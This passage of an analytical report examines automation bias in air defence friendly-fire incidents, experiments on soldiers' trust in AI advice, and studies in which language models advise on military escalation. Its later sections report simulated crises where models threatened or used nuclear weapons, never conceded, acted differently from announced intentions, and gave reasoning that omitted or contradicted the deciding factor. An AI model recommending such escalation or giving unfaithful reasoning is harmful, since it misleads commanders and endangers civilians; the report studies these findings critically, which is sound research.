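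The Army had encouraged this habit. Its 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default, because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Critics said training consisted of "rote drills" and gave soldiers little practice in judgement. Patriot also had a reputation for success from the 1991 Gulf War. Kahn and colleagues quote a description of the resulting attitude as "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question".

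Training alone might not have prevented the British deaths. A crew needs other information, such as a flight plan or a second radar's track, to judge that the software is wrong, and the battery that shot down the Tornado had very little. The Army also had reason for its haste, because Patriot units did face real ballistic missiles in that war, and a crew that stopped to investigate every alert could have let one through.

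### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, an American crew made nearly the opposite mistake. The cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The ship's Aegis system, which combines its radar, computers and missiles, tracked the aircraft's climb correctly and received its civilian code.

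The crew believed the airliner was an Iranian fighter descending towards the ship. They had reason to expect one, because an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before, and intelligence had suggested an attack that weekend. The captain fired two missiles, which killed all 290 people on board. Investigators compared the crew's reports with the data Aegis had recorded and found that the system had worked properly.

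Kahn and colleagues present this as a case of bias against automation. That seems too strong, because there is little evidence that anyone saw a correct reading and decided not to believe it. Under great stress, sailors expected a fighter and misread or misreported the numbers. The system had the correct data, but its design made them hard to see. The large screens in the command room did not show altitude, and an operator had to compare successive figures on a small display to tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending.

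A warning to trust the computer less might have saved the Tornado in 2003, but it would not have helped the airliner and could have made the crew of the Vincennes even less likely to recheck the altitude figures.

### Similar machines, different doctrines

Aegis and Patriot offer similar levels of automation, which Kahn and colleagues compare mode by mode:

| Who does what | Aegis (Navy) | Patriot (Army) |
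|---|---|---|
| Crew identifies each track and decides whether to fire | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| Software identifies tracks | Three separate settings, for IFF checks, identification and removing clutter | Automatic identification mode |
| Software picks out threats, a person fires | Auto SM | Semi-automatic engagement mode |
| Software fires unless a person stops it | Auto-Special | Automatic engagement mode |

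In the last row, a person can only interrupt the system, so both systems are autonomous weapons under the Pentagon's definition when they operate this way. In the row above, a human is in the loop.

The Army favoured more automation for speed, while the Navy had several qualified sailors work on identifying each track, which they could do by hand even when the software was doing it too. A Navy training manual from 1991 warned that IFF equipment might well malfunction and told crews to get as many aircraft as possible to look at an unidentified contact. The same passage said that if time was short and no correct reply came, the crew must assume the contact was an enemy, so a hurried crew on a ship with broken IFF would treat its own aircraft as hostile.

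Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation's policies can cause automation bias or help prevent it, and that neither approach prevents every accident. The first point is plausible because the Patriot crews followed their instructions closely. But the comparison can't show which doctrine is safer. It rests on a handful of accidents in different wars, and a crew defending against ballistic missiles has less time to decide than a ship's crew tracking an airliner.

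### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Houthi forces in Yemen had just fired drones and cruise missiles at the ships. As American jets returned to the carrier, the cruiser's Aegis displays showed two of them as "unknown" instead of "friendly". The crew then misidentified them as anti-ship cruise missiles.

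Sailors on the cruiser believed that all the American aircraft had landed. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), they also had a "false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. Link 16, the radio network over which friendly ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening, and IFF had been failing on and off for weeks.

The captain fired two missiles about a minute apart. The first jet's crew saw the missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. The ship targeted a third jet but did not fire. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us", yet the strike group's watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

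The Navy's investigators put most of the blame on the captain, whose decision they called "neither reasonable nor prudent". Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reported that the investigators also faulted the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. According to a passage quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025), sailors across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shooting but did not challenge the decision forcefully enough.

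Equipment played a larger part than the Navy's public summary suggests. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) mentions only poor joint training, cohesion and backup. The investigation, as quoted in The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, lists several kinds of IFF failure that the sailors on watch did not know about. The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft overhead also had problems. A Navy official told reporters that the IFF fault was not limited to cruisers, and the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis software.

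The crew's ignorance of the IFF faults matters a great deal in judging them. Suppose, using invented percentages, that working equipment gets a reply from 99% of friendly aircraft and never gets one from a missile. A missile is then 100 times as likely as a friendly aircraft to give no reply, so the lack of a reply is strong evidence of a missile. If the equipment is broken 30% of the time, a missile is only about three times as likely to give no reply. A sailor who doesn't know about the fault will treat weak evidence as strong, however careful he is. That makes the shootdown a case of automation bias, but the people who knew about the faults and didn't pass that information on were partly responsible.

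But the captain had other evidence, and investigators judged his decision against all of it. The cruiser had been with the strike group for only seven of the previous 45 days and had not helped plan that day's air strikes, so its crew knew less than they should have about where the jets would be. The admiral commanding naval forces in the region wrote that he too had failed, by not recognising how the risks were adding up.

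Other recent losses lack the published findings needed for a similar analysis. Three US F-15s crashed in Kuwait in March 2026, and Zee News' *US-made Kuwaiti jet mistakenly shot down 3 US F-15s, finds preliminary probe* reports that investigators suspect a Kuwaiti pilot shot them down by mistake. Friendly fire is also one of several possible causes of an F-16's crash near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December, according to JNS's *'WSJ': US probing whether friendly fire downed F-16 near Hormuz*.

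### Real attacks that raised no alarm

Warning systems and their operators have missed several drones in recent years, for different reasons. At Tower 22, an American base in Jordan, a radar picked up an unknown object on 28 January 2024. About 90 minutes earlier, an intelligence report had warned that militias were discussing attacks in the area, and the base's second-in-command had told the watch team to stay vigilant. But according to the Iran Times's report on the Army's investigation, nobody judged the object to be a threat or ordered the troops to take cover. Four minutes later, a drone hit the living quarters and killed three soldiers.

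The Army's investigators blamed the base's leaders for failing to "visualize risk". Stars and Stripes (2025) points to an apparent contradiction, since the Army command for the Middle East had turned down requests for a better radar and for a system that could shoot down drones. But the crew did get a radar detection and had four minutes to sound an alarm, which would have done little harm if it had proved needless.

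In September 2025, the Israeli air force's systems detected a Houthi drone but did not classify it as hostile, so no sirens sounded and no interceptors responded before it hit Ramon Airport and lightly injured eight people. Ynet's *IDF: Houthi drone that hit Ramon Airport was not identified as 'hostile'* reported that an initial inquiry found no technical malfunction. The drone resembled others that Israel had intercepted. It isn't clear from these findings whether a person or a program decided how to classify the drone.

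No radar detected the drone that hit the command post at Port Shuaiba in March 2026, so it never reached that stage. Soldiers had been in bunkers since an alarm at 7 a.m. At about 9:38 a loudspeaker announced "all clear", and they took off their protective gear and went back to work. The drone struck about 20 minutes later, according to the Army report described in The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). The report concluded that the Army had made every effort to prevent casualties, but some soldiers' sworn statements in it describe poor security.

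Commanders had moved the post to the port partly because they thought Iran was unlikely to attack it, according to KJLH's *Army investigation indicates air defenses failed in deadly Kuwait attack*. The soldiers who left the bunkers were relying on the absence of sensor alerts and an official announcement. It would be harsh to call this automation bias, since they could not stay in bunkers for the whole war and had no sign that the radars had missed something. The announcement was only as reliable as the radars were at detecting drones, and few who heard it could have known how reliable that was.

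### What carries over to AI

An AI system that received NORAD's test data, or no IFF reply from the jets near the Gettysburg, would have had the same faulty information to work with. Hawley's finding probably applies to AI systems too, because it concerns whether the crew has independent grounds to disagree. A soldier who approves every label will approve the wrong ones, whether they come from a written rule or a trained network.

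Repairs may be harder with AI. After the Tornado's loss, investigators could read the software's definition of an anti-radiation missile, see that it was too broad and recommend a narrower one. A trained network has no such line to edit. Engineers would have to retrain it and test it again, and the new version could make mistakes that the old one did not. (Fixed rules don't guarantee an explanation either, as the unexplained failure of 1979 showed.)

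AI could also make false information more convincing. In June 1980, officers dismissed the false missiles partly because the numbers were random and differed between command posts. Software that merged every input into one consistent picture might remove such discrepancies before anyone saw them. SAC's remedy was to compare NORAD's processed warning with the sensor data, which crews can do only if the system still shows them that data.

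On the other hand, software could catch some of the human errors in these cases. On the Vincennes, even a simple program could have compared the crew's report of a descending aircraft with the recorded altitudes and warned them that the aircraft was climbing. The crew of the Gettysburg would have been harder to help, because such a program would have needed the IFF and Link 16 data that had failed.

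## Do soldiers and officers over-trust AI advice?

Accidents such as the Patriot shootings of 2003 can't show how often soldiers trust a machine too much. Experiments are better suited to this because researchers control when the advice is wrong and record every response, but their results conflict. Civilians often followed bad advice, while soldiers and trainee officers followed it less often, and some seem to have rejected good advice too.

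### A robot that guessed

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) put 135 civilians in charge of a simulated armed drone, after reminding them that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight grey pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant said from memory which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot, either in the room or projected on a screen, gave its opinion. The participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

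The robot told participants that it could be wrong and that the decisions were theirs, but not that its advice was random. When it disagreed with them, they reversed their identification 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%, close to chance. They also reversed 61.9% of their decisions about whether to fire. When the robot agreed, they kept their answer 98.8% of the time.

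They were selective about when they gave way. If their first answers were as accurate in the rounds with disagreement as they were overall, these figures imply that they abandoned about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones. Those who held out against the robot had initially been more confident, at 66 out of 100, compared with 49 for those who gave in.

This was automation bias in the sense used so far, because random advice warrants no reliance. But the participants were not clearly foolish to follow it. They were right 72% of the time by themselves, so following the robot would have helped only if it was right more often than that. They couldn't tell whether it was, because nobody told them after each round who had been right. Participants who thought the robot more intelligent were more likely to follow it.

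The experiment also had no human adviser, so it doesn't show that people defer to machines in particular. Participants might have given way just as often to a colleague who was guessing. A second experiment, with 423 people, compared virtual robots that varied in how humanlike they were. Participants again reversed most of their identifications when the robot disagreed, and they trusted the most humanlike robot slightly more than the least humanlike one.

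### Knowing a little about AI

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own forces or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds, in which they were told whether each answer was right, they completed ten real rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In most of the real rounds, they then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training.

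Participants changed their answer after 23% of recommendations. When the adviser was an AI, the rate depended on participants' background in AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured with questions about knowledge, familiarity and experience. They estimate that the rate was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. They attribute this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. In their view, novices avoid AI, beginners rely on it too much, and people who know more rely on it about as much as they should.

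The data don't establish the second half of that explanation, because the rates count every change of answer, whether it introduced a mistake or corrected one. A beginner who changes 25% of her answers may be following more bad advice than an expert who changes 16%, or more good advice, or both. The curve is good evidence about who is most open to advice from AI, but showing over-reliance would require separate rates for right and wrong advice. The upper end of the curve is also based on relatively few people. Three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on a 0-to-1 index, and only 25 of roughly 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

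How the researchers described the adviser had a smaller effect. Calling an algorithm extensively tested raised the rate of switching by less than two percentage points. Participants followed humans more often than AI when the adviser was described as well tested, but followed AI more often when it was described as still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may prefer an unfinished algorithm to a partly trained analyst.

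The researchers surveyed the general public partly because they saw no reason to expect soldiers to do this kind of task differently, but their next experiment suggested a reason why soldiers might.

### West Point cadets and wrong advice

For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. The average age in both groups was about 22.

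The main analysis covers AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of these rounds and civilians in 9.0%. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of them.

The 3.9% and 9.0% figures understate how often people followed wrong advice, because they include rounds with right advice, in which nobody could make this mistake. The cadets' figure, for example, is 20 of all 516 rounds. If half the advice was wrong, cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of about 258 rounds, or 8%, and civilians in 143 of about 796, or 18%. A regression limited to rounds with wrong advice gives almost the same rates, 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, AI background, and attitudes to AI.

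The 45% figure is more misleading. Kahn and colleagues counted right advice as rejected whenever a participant kept their first answer, but participants who were already right had no reason to change it. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, about 524 rounds should have included advice. The actual total was 516, which is close enough to suggest that it includes rounds in which the algorithm agreed with the participant's first answer.

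Cadets were right 77% of the time in practice, which allows a rough correction. If they did equally well in the real rounds, their first answer already matched the right advice in about 199 of 258 cases. They kept their answer in 229 cases, so they actually rejected right advice in about 30. That is much closer to the 20 times they followed wrong advice.

Civilians were right only 52% of the time in practice, so the same calculation leaves about 304 real rejections. On these assumptions, when correct advice contradicted their first answer, cadets rejected it about half the time and civilians about four-fifths of the time. These estimates could be well off, because practice had no time limit and showed the whole aircraft. But they show how two groups with the same 45% could differ greatly. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the algorithm from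 people's confidence in their own answers.

### Are the cadets better calibrated, or better at the task?

A score of 52% on a choice between two answers is little better than guessing, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. The cadets may therefore have resisted wrong advice mainly because they could see it was wrong. The gap remained after the regression adjusted for practice scores, which is evidence against this explanation. But five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill, so the adjustment probably removed only part of the effect of skill.

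Another problem is that the civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when people had much more experience of AI tools. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI had probably changed little. The first reply is right about the task, but people's willingness to believe an algorithm could still have changed. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited took part, for a very small course bonus, and 72% of those who did were men, compared with 43% of the civilians.

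The cadets' attitudes do suggest some caution about AI, although they found it more exciting than the civilians did. The share of civilians who thought AI was more accurate than humans was about 27 percentage points larger than the share who disagreed. Among the cadets, the share who disagreed was larger by 7 points.

Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser was described as well tested, and it made little difference whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm. Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of good calibration, and giving more weight to well-tested advisers would be sensible outside the laboratory. But in the experiment, the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than the other. The cadets were relying on a claim about testing that they couldn't check, much as a unit does when a contractor delivers new software.

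### Israeli personnel and decisions to strike

The largest experimental study of military personnel, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), found no evidence of automation bias. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a close replica of an AI system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, according to Shereshevsky's summary. The difference was greatest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

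Shereshevsky's summary gives the direction of these differences but not their size, so it doesn't show whether many approvals depended on the source. A desire for revenge, being male and conservative politics were among the other factors that raised approval rates, according to a reader's summary of the paper's tables in a comment on *AI for Military Support* (2026), a post on Schneier on Security, a security expert's blog.

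This study used a large military sample and realistic software, so it is better evidence about soldiers than a survey of civilians. But it compares trust in a machine with trust in a person, and either could be too high. Suppose, with invented numbers, that participants approve 70% of strikes recommended by an officer and 60% of those recommended by the software, when the evidence justifies only 50%. They would over-trust both, even though they trust the officer more, and those advised by the software would be closer to the correct rate. A lower approval rate for AI is algorithm aversion only if the software deserved at least as much trust as the officer.

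The result is also hard to reconcile with reports that officers approved names from Lavender in about 20 seconds, though both could be accurate. An officer in an experiment has no commander waiting for more targets, and another reader of Schneier on Security wondered whether the participants acted differently because they knew researchers were studying them.

### What senior officers say they would trust

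Some senior American officers say they strongly distrust AI. One told Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is" (*AI, trust, and the war room*, 2026). In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges. Nearly 100 gave usable answers, according to *Trust but Verify*, a Modern War Institute article in which he discusses the survey.

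Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology that the Army was using in a large war, and rated how much they trusted it. The descriptions varied randomly in nine features, such as accuracy, human control and the number of civilians killed. This method, called a conjoint survey, lets researchers estimate how each feature separately affects trust.

Civilian deaths affected the officers' trust most. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust was 0.31 lower at the highest death toll than at the lowest. Trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 for systems that shared control with a person and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. International regulation raised trust by about 0.09 compared with none. Whether China or France was using the same technology made no clear difference, so these officers did not seem to trust AI more just because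 a rival had it.

Lushenko later gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, who train to become officers while attending universities across the United States. These cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did and accepted less accurate systems, especially when the systems contributed most to the mission. The West Point cadets' caution may therefore not be typical of young officers as a whole.

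These officers and cadets rated descriptions and received no advice, so the surveys can't show whether they would over-rely on it. The Patriot crews of 2003 might have given equally sensible answers to a questionnaire. The results are more useful for judging which systems officers will accept than for predicting what an officer will do with a minute left to decide.

### Labels that made no difference

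In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe 2024 experiments with 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Using a computer mouse, each trainee played a gunner protecting soldiers on patrol in 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each. A stranger appeared carrying a weapon in some clips and a phone or camera in others, and the trainee decided whether to shoot. The rules allowed shooting only after positive identification of hostile intent. Some clips had labels that imitated image-recognition software, and some of those labels were wrong.

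The labels, whether right or wrong, had no statistically significant effect on how many mistakes the trainees made.

Accurate labels could have prevented many of the trainees' mistakes in the simulation if the trainees had acted on them. If the researchers used an ordinary logistic model, their estimates for the clearer version of one set of clips imply that trainees chose correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger had a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when the stranger had a camera. In the camera clips, the wrong choice was to shoot someone who posed no threat.

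In the other set of clips, trainees were right about 95% of the time, so labels could hardly have improved their decisions.

Dobos and colleagues had warned the trainees that labels might be wrong, which may have led some to ignore the labels. The researchers also suggest that people prefer what they can see for themselves, even when they believe the software is probably accurate. The experiment was small, with 972 decisions spread over several kinds of clip. Given the margin of error on the effect of correct labels, the 29% could be anywhere from roughly 22% to 38%, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

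### Why the results differ

Participants in these experiments differed in how well they could check the advice, which may explain much of the disagreement:

| Experiment | Participants | Means of checking the advice | Response to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | 135 civilians in the first experiment | Memory of a picture seen for under a second | Reversed 58% of identifications when the robot disagreed |
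| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults | A partly hidden aircraft; in harder rounds, one feature fully hidden | Changed 16–25% of all answers, depending on their background in AI |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 civilians | A guide that matched the visible features | Followed wrong advice 8% of the time (cadets) and 18% (civilians) |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | More or less detailed information about the strike | Approved fewer strikes than on human advice |
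| Dobos and colleagues | 81 trainee officers | Video of the person | No detectable effect |

People relied most on the machine when they had only a fading memory to check its advice against, and least when they could watch the person on the screen. That makes sense, since advice is worth more to someone who can't see the answer. Expertise also reduces reliance, because it makes the same picture easier to read. A cadet who knows the tail shapes can have a reason to disagree with the machine where a civilian has none. This fits Hawley's finding that Patriot crews had little independent basis for refusing a recommendation.

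The studies also used different measures. Holbrook and colleagues' 58% covers only rounds in which the robot disagreed with the participant, while Horowitz and Kahn's 23% covers all rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn's advice was random, so it would have contradicted participants about half the time. If nearly all changes of answer came in those rounds, people followed contradictory advice about 46% of the time, which is much closer to 58%. Also, when a participant was right and the algorithm agreed, Kahn and colleagues appear to have counted an unchanged answer as a rejection of correct advice, but Holbrook and colleagues counted it as agreement.

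Feedback could change the results in either direction. Horowitz and Kahn told participants how well they had done during practice but introduced the AI adviser only afterwards, so nobody could learn how reliable it was. Lushenko cites research showing that people often begin with high trust in AI and lose it as they see it make mistakes. A crew that uses the same system for months can learn how reliable it is, at least for common events, but may never see enough true and false alarms to judge its reliability for rare attacks.

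High stakes don't always make people reject a machine's advice. The Israeli participants preferred human advice most when civilians were at risk. Holbrook and colleagues' participants were less willing to change an answer of "ally" than one of "enemy", which suggests that they were reluctant to kill on the robot's advice. In those cases the danger was mainly to other people, whereas the Patriot crews believed that a missile was coming at them. To someone in that position, firing may seem the safe choice.

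None of these experiments gave participants a second demanding task at the same time. A busy watch officer must give up other work to check an alarm, as the students tested by Manzey and colleagues had to. Horowitz and Kahn also note that earlier research links time pressure to more automation bias. Officers in a crowded command post may therefore over-trust AI advice more often than the low rates among cadets suggest.

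### Long shifts and silent screens

The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and participants had to respond to an aircraft in every round. A real operator may watch an empty screen for hours every night for a week. Lushenko acknowledges that his survey couldn't reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis, or show how trust changes over time. The other experiments have the same limits and at most show how people respond when they are fresh.

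The experiments also provide almost no evidence about the form of automation bias in which a person fails to act because the software gives no alert. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own work. In their rounds without advice, participants gave one answer and could not revise it. Participants asked to identify an aircraft also already knew that it needed attention, whereas the soldiers at Port Shuaiba did not know there was a drone to look for.

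Researchers would need a long time to test properly whether operators notice threats that the software misses. If one threat appears in each eight-hour shift and the software misses one in 20, an operator will face one missed threat every 160 hours on average. The researchers could make misses more frequent, but participants would soon learn not to rely on the absence of an alert and would start watching for themselves, so the test would measure their behaviour with a bad system. For now, most of the evidence on such misses in war comes from accidents, where it is hard to know what an operator would have noticed without the software.

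Participants also usually decided alone, without standing orders like the guidance Patriot crews followed. Kahn and colleagues point out that procedures calling for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants may cause harm even if no individual is biased. They suggest testing this in experiments with teams. A soldier who would reject a wrong recommendation in a survey might still approve it if he had been trained and ordered to do so and the officer beside him told him to.

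### What happens when the software improves

Over-trust may not become less of a problem as AI makes fewer mistakes. Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review of research on automation bias, as quoted by Kahn and colleagues, reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with "constantly highly accurate" automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A likely reason is that people who rarely catch mistakes stop looking for them.

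Relying more on a more accurate system is partly justified, because checking takes time and finds fewer mistakes. But the extra reliance can cancel the benefit of better software. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system is wrong in 5% of its recommendations and its users catch 90% of the mistakes. Then 0.5% of all recommendations are mistakes that get through. If an improved version is wrong only 1% of the time, but its users check less carefully and catch just 20% of the mistakes, the share that gets through rises to 0.8%. It would fall below 0.5% only if users caught more than half of the improved version's mistakes.

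So an army can't assume that a human check that worked on an early version will work on a later one. Each time the software improves, it would need to measure how many mistakes the users catch and how many recommendations they handle. If the improved system in the example made ten times as many recommendations, 16 times as many mistakes would get through.

Kahn and colleagues conclude from the review that higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely. They may be right, but the comparison doesn't isolate accuracy, because when automation varies between high and low accuracy, it is less accurate on average and its users also see more mistakes. If seeing mistakes keeps people alert, the greatest risk may come from a system that works almost perfectly for months and is then used in new conditions. A crew that took Maven from the desert to the Philippines, where its object recognition did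 badly, might have kept trusting it as much as they had in the desert.

In the experiments with random advice, the adviser was wrong about half the time, and participants made only 10 or 12 decisions. The user of a very good system might receive 500 correct recommendations in a row before the first wrong one, a situation these experiments did not test.

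## How reliable is strategic advice from language models?

The questions in those experiments had right answers, because each aircraft either was or wasn't friendly. An officer can also ask a language model a question with no correct answer to check against, such as whether to send a brigade to the border town where 40 vehicles have appeared. In 2026, researchers asked models hundreds of thousands of questions of this general kind. The results give reason not to act on a single answer, though they are weaker evidence about the advice that an officer with a real staff and real intelligence would get.

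### From a situation report to a recommendation

A language model answers a situation report and drafts a plan the same way, by generating one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token that could come next and picks one. The probabilities come from training on huge amounts of writing, and then on answers that people or other software have graded.

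Most systems pick each token partly at random, with likelier tokens coming up more often. In an invented example, a model that has read the border report and written "The brigade should" gives "move" a probability of 55% and "stay" 40%. If it picks "move", it will go on to give reasons for moving, such as deterrence, the danger of surprise and the short road to the town. In about 40 runs out of 100, the same model would argue for staying, probably just as convincingly. A commander who reads only one of these answers sees a confident case but not the probabilities behind it.

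Many models now write out some reasoning before they answer, so the choice rarely depends on a single word. This often improves the answer. But models generate the reasoning by the same process as the answer, and an explanation can leave out the factor that decided the result, according to earlier research cited in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026). A model can also mention a risk without accounting for it in its recommendation. In one of the simulated nuclear crises described in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4 played a national leader and wrote that it might be "under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", but threatened a strategic nuclear strike in the same turn.

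### Chatbots in the Pentagon

The US Defense Department already offers general-purpose language models to its workforce of more than three million. Its platform, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and the department added versions of ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*. About 1.7 million people had used the platform by then. The department intends its version of ChatGPT for unclassified documents, including planning and policy work. Edwards (2026) reports in *Cameron Stanley* that users had built more than 100,000 custom agents by July and that Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, wants to take the platform to higher classification levels.

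These figures don't show how many officers ask for advice in a crisis. But paperwork can also shape a decision. If a planner uses a chatbot to narrow five options to two, that affects which options the general reads. Claude's reported role in ranking targets within Maven is much closer to the fighting than paperwork is.

### Do models lean towards force?

Rivera and colleagues started this line of research in 2024 by putting five language models in charge of simulated nations. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally turned to violence or nuclear weapons, according to a summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026).

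In February 2026, Payne reported the most dramatic results since then. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced what they intended to do, but were free to act differently. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games.

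That percentage is less extreme than it sounds. An average game had about 16 turns and so about 31 decisions. If each decision had a one-in-ten chance of crossing the nuclear threshold, independently of the others, about 96% of games would cross it. Payne also built in random accidents that replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and these caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. The models were also playing to win, and in some scenarios a leader was told that the opportunity might not come again.

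The lack of concessions is harder to explain away. Eight of the 30 options conceded something to the other side, but no model chose any of them in about 650 decisions, even when it was losing badly. This may be partly because the game always ended with a winner, which gave players little reason to concede. But real crises often end because someone concedes something, so an adviser that never suggests doing so would be a poor one.

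In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked language models for recommendations instead of staging a game. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which real country was making the decision and adding sentences to the text. Eight models answered each prompt five times, producing about 380,000 answers in August 2026.

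In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. Depending on the model, between 8% and 23% of answers recommended a nuclear option, nearly always a threat. Every model recommended using nuclear force in less than 2% of its answers.

This result is much milder than Payne's, and the task is closer to an adviser's. The scenarios have no correct answers, and a threat may sometimes be the best choice, so the result doesn't show that the models were too aggressive. Still, an adviser that suggests a nuclear threat in one crisis out of five could make such threats seem more ordinary than they are, a worry Jensen and colleagues raise.

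### The same question, asked again

On only 43% of the escalation prompts did a model give the same answer all five times. The models weren't simply guessing, because random picks from five options would match all five times in well under 1% of cases, and on about two-thirds of prompts at least four of the five answers agreed. But on 24% of prompts, the same model gave both a nuclear and a non-nuclear answer. On about 11%, its answers included both a nuclear option and no escalation at all. (The researchers shuffled the order of the options for each run, which may have caused a little of this, although the models favoured particular positions only slightly.)

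Inconsistent answers can make a model look more warlike than it is. DeepSeek-V3.2 had one of the two highest rates of nuclear answers, but 78% of those answers came from prompts where it gave a non-nuclear answer in another run. Consistency also doesn't guarantee caution. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model, with five matching answers on 72% of prompts, but it recommended nuclear use more often than any other model.

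An engineer can make a model's answers more repeatable by lowering its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks each token. Jensen and colleagues set it to 1. At zero, the model always picks the most likely token. The commander at the border would then read "move" nearly every time and would be even less likely to learn that "stay" was almost as probable.

Giving the model a narrower task may be more useful. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) had AI referees rule on 378 moves in a crisis exercise, then ran the same referees again with the same dice rolls. Between runs, 14% to 16% of outcomes changed when the referees set the odds of success freely, compared with 3% to 6% when they could only adjust a number from a rulebook. By analogy, a headquarters might get steadier advice by asking a model to amend a standing plan rather than invent one. Epstein notes that a stable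 ruling may still be wrong.

### Japanese, deadlines and the law

Rewording a prompt can change a model's advice more than rerunning the same prompt does. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise Alpha, a nuclear-armed country that could destroy its rival with no risk of retaliation. The tests covered three scenarios and four languages, with 30 runs of each combination. The table gives the share of runs in which each of four models launched, in English and in Japanese.

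| Model | Alpha is losing | The sides are level | Alpha is winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% / 43% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% / 90% | 93% / 17% | 40% / 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 53% / 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 93% | 100% / 97% |

Touchent then separated the language of the question from the language of the reasoning, using Claude Sonnet and the scenario in which Alpha is winning. With the question in English, Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses on their victims, and that reasoning in Japanese draws on those associations. This explanation is plausible but hard to test without the training data.

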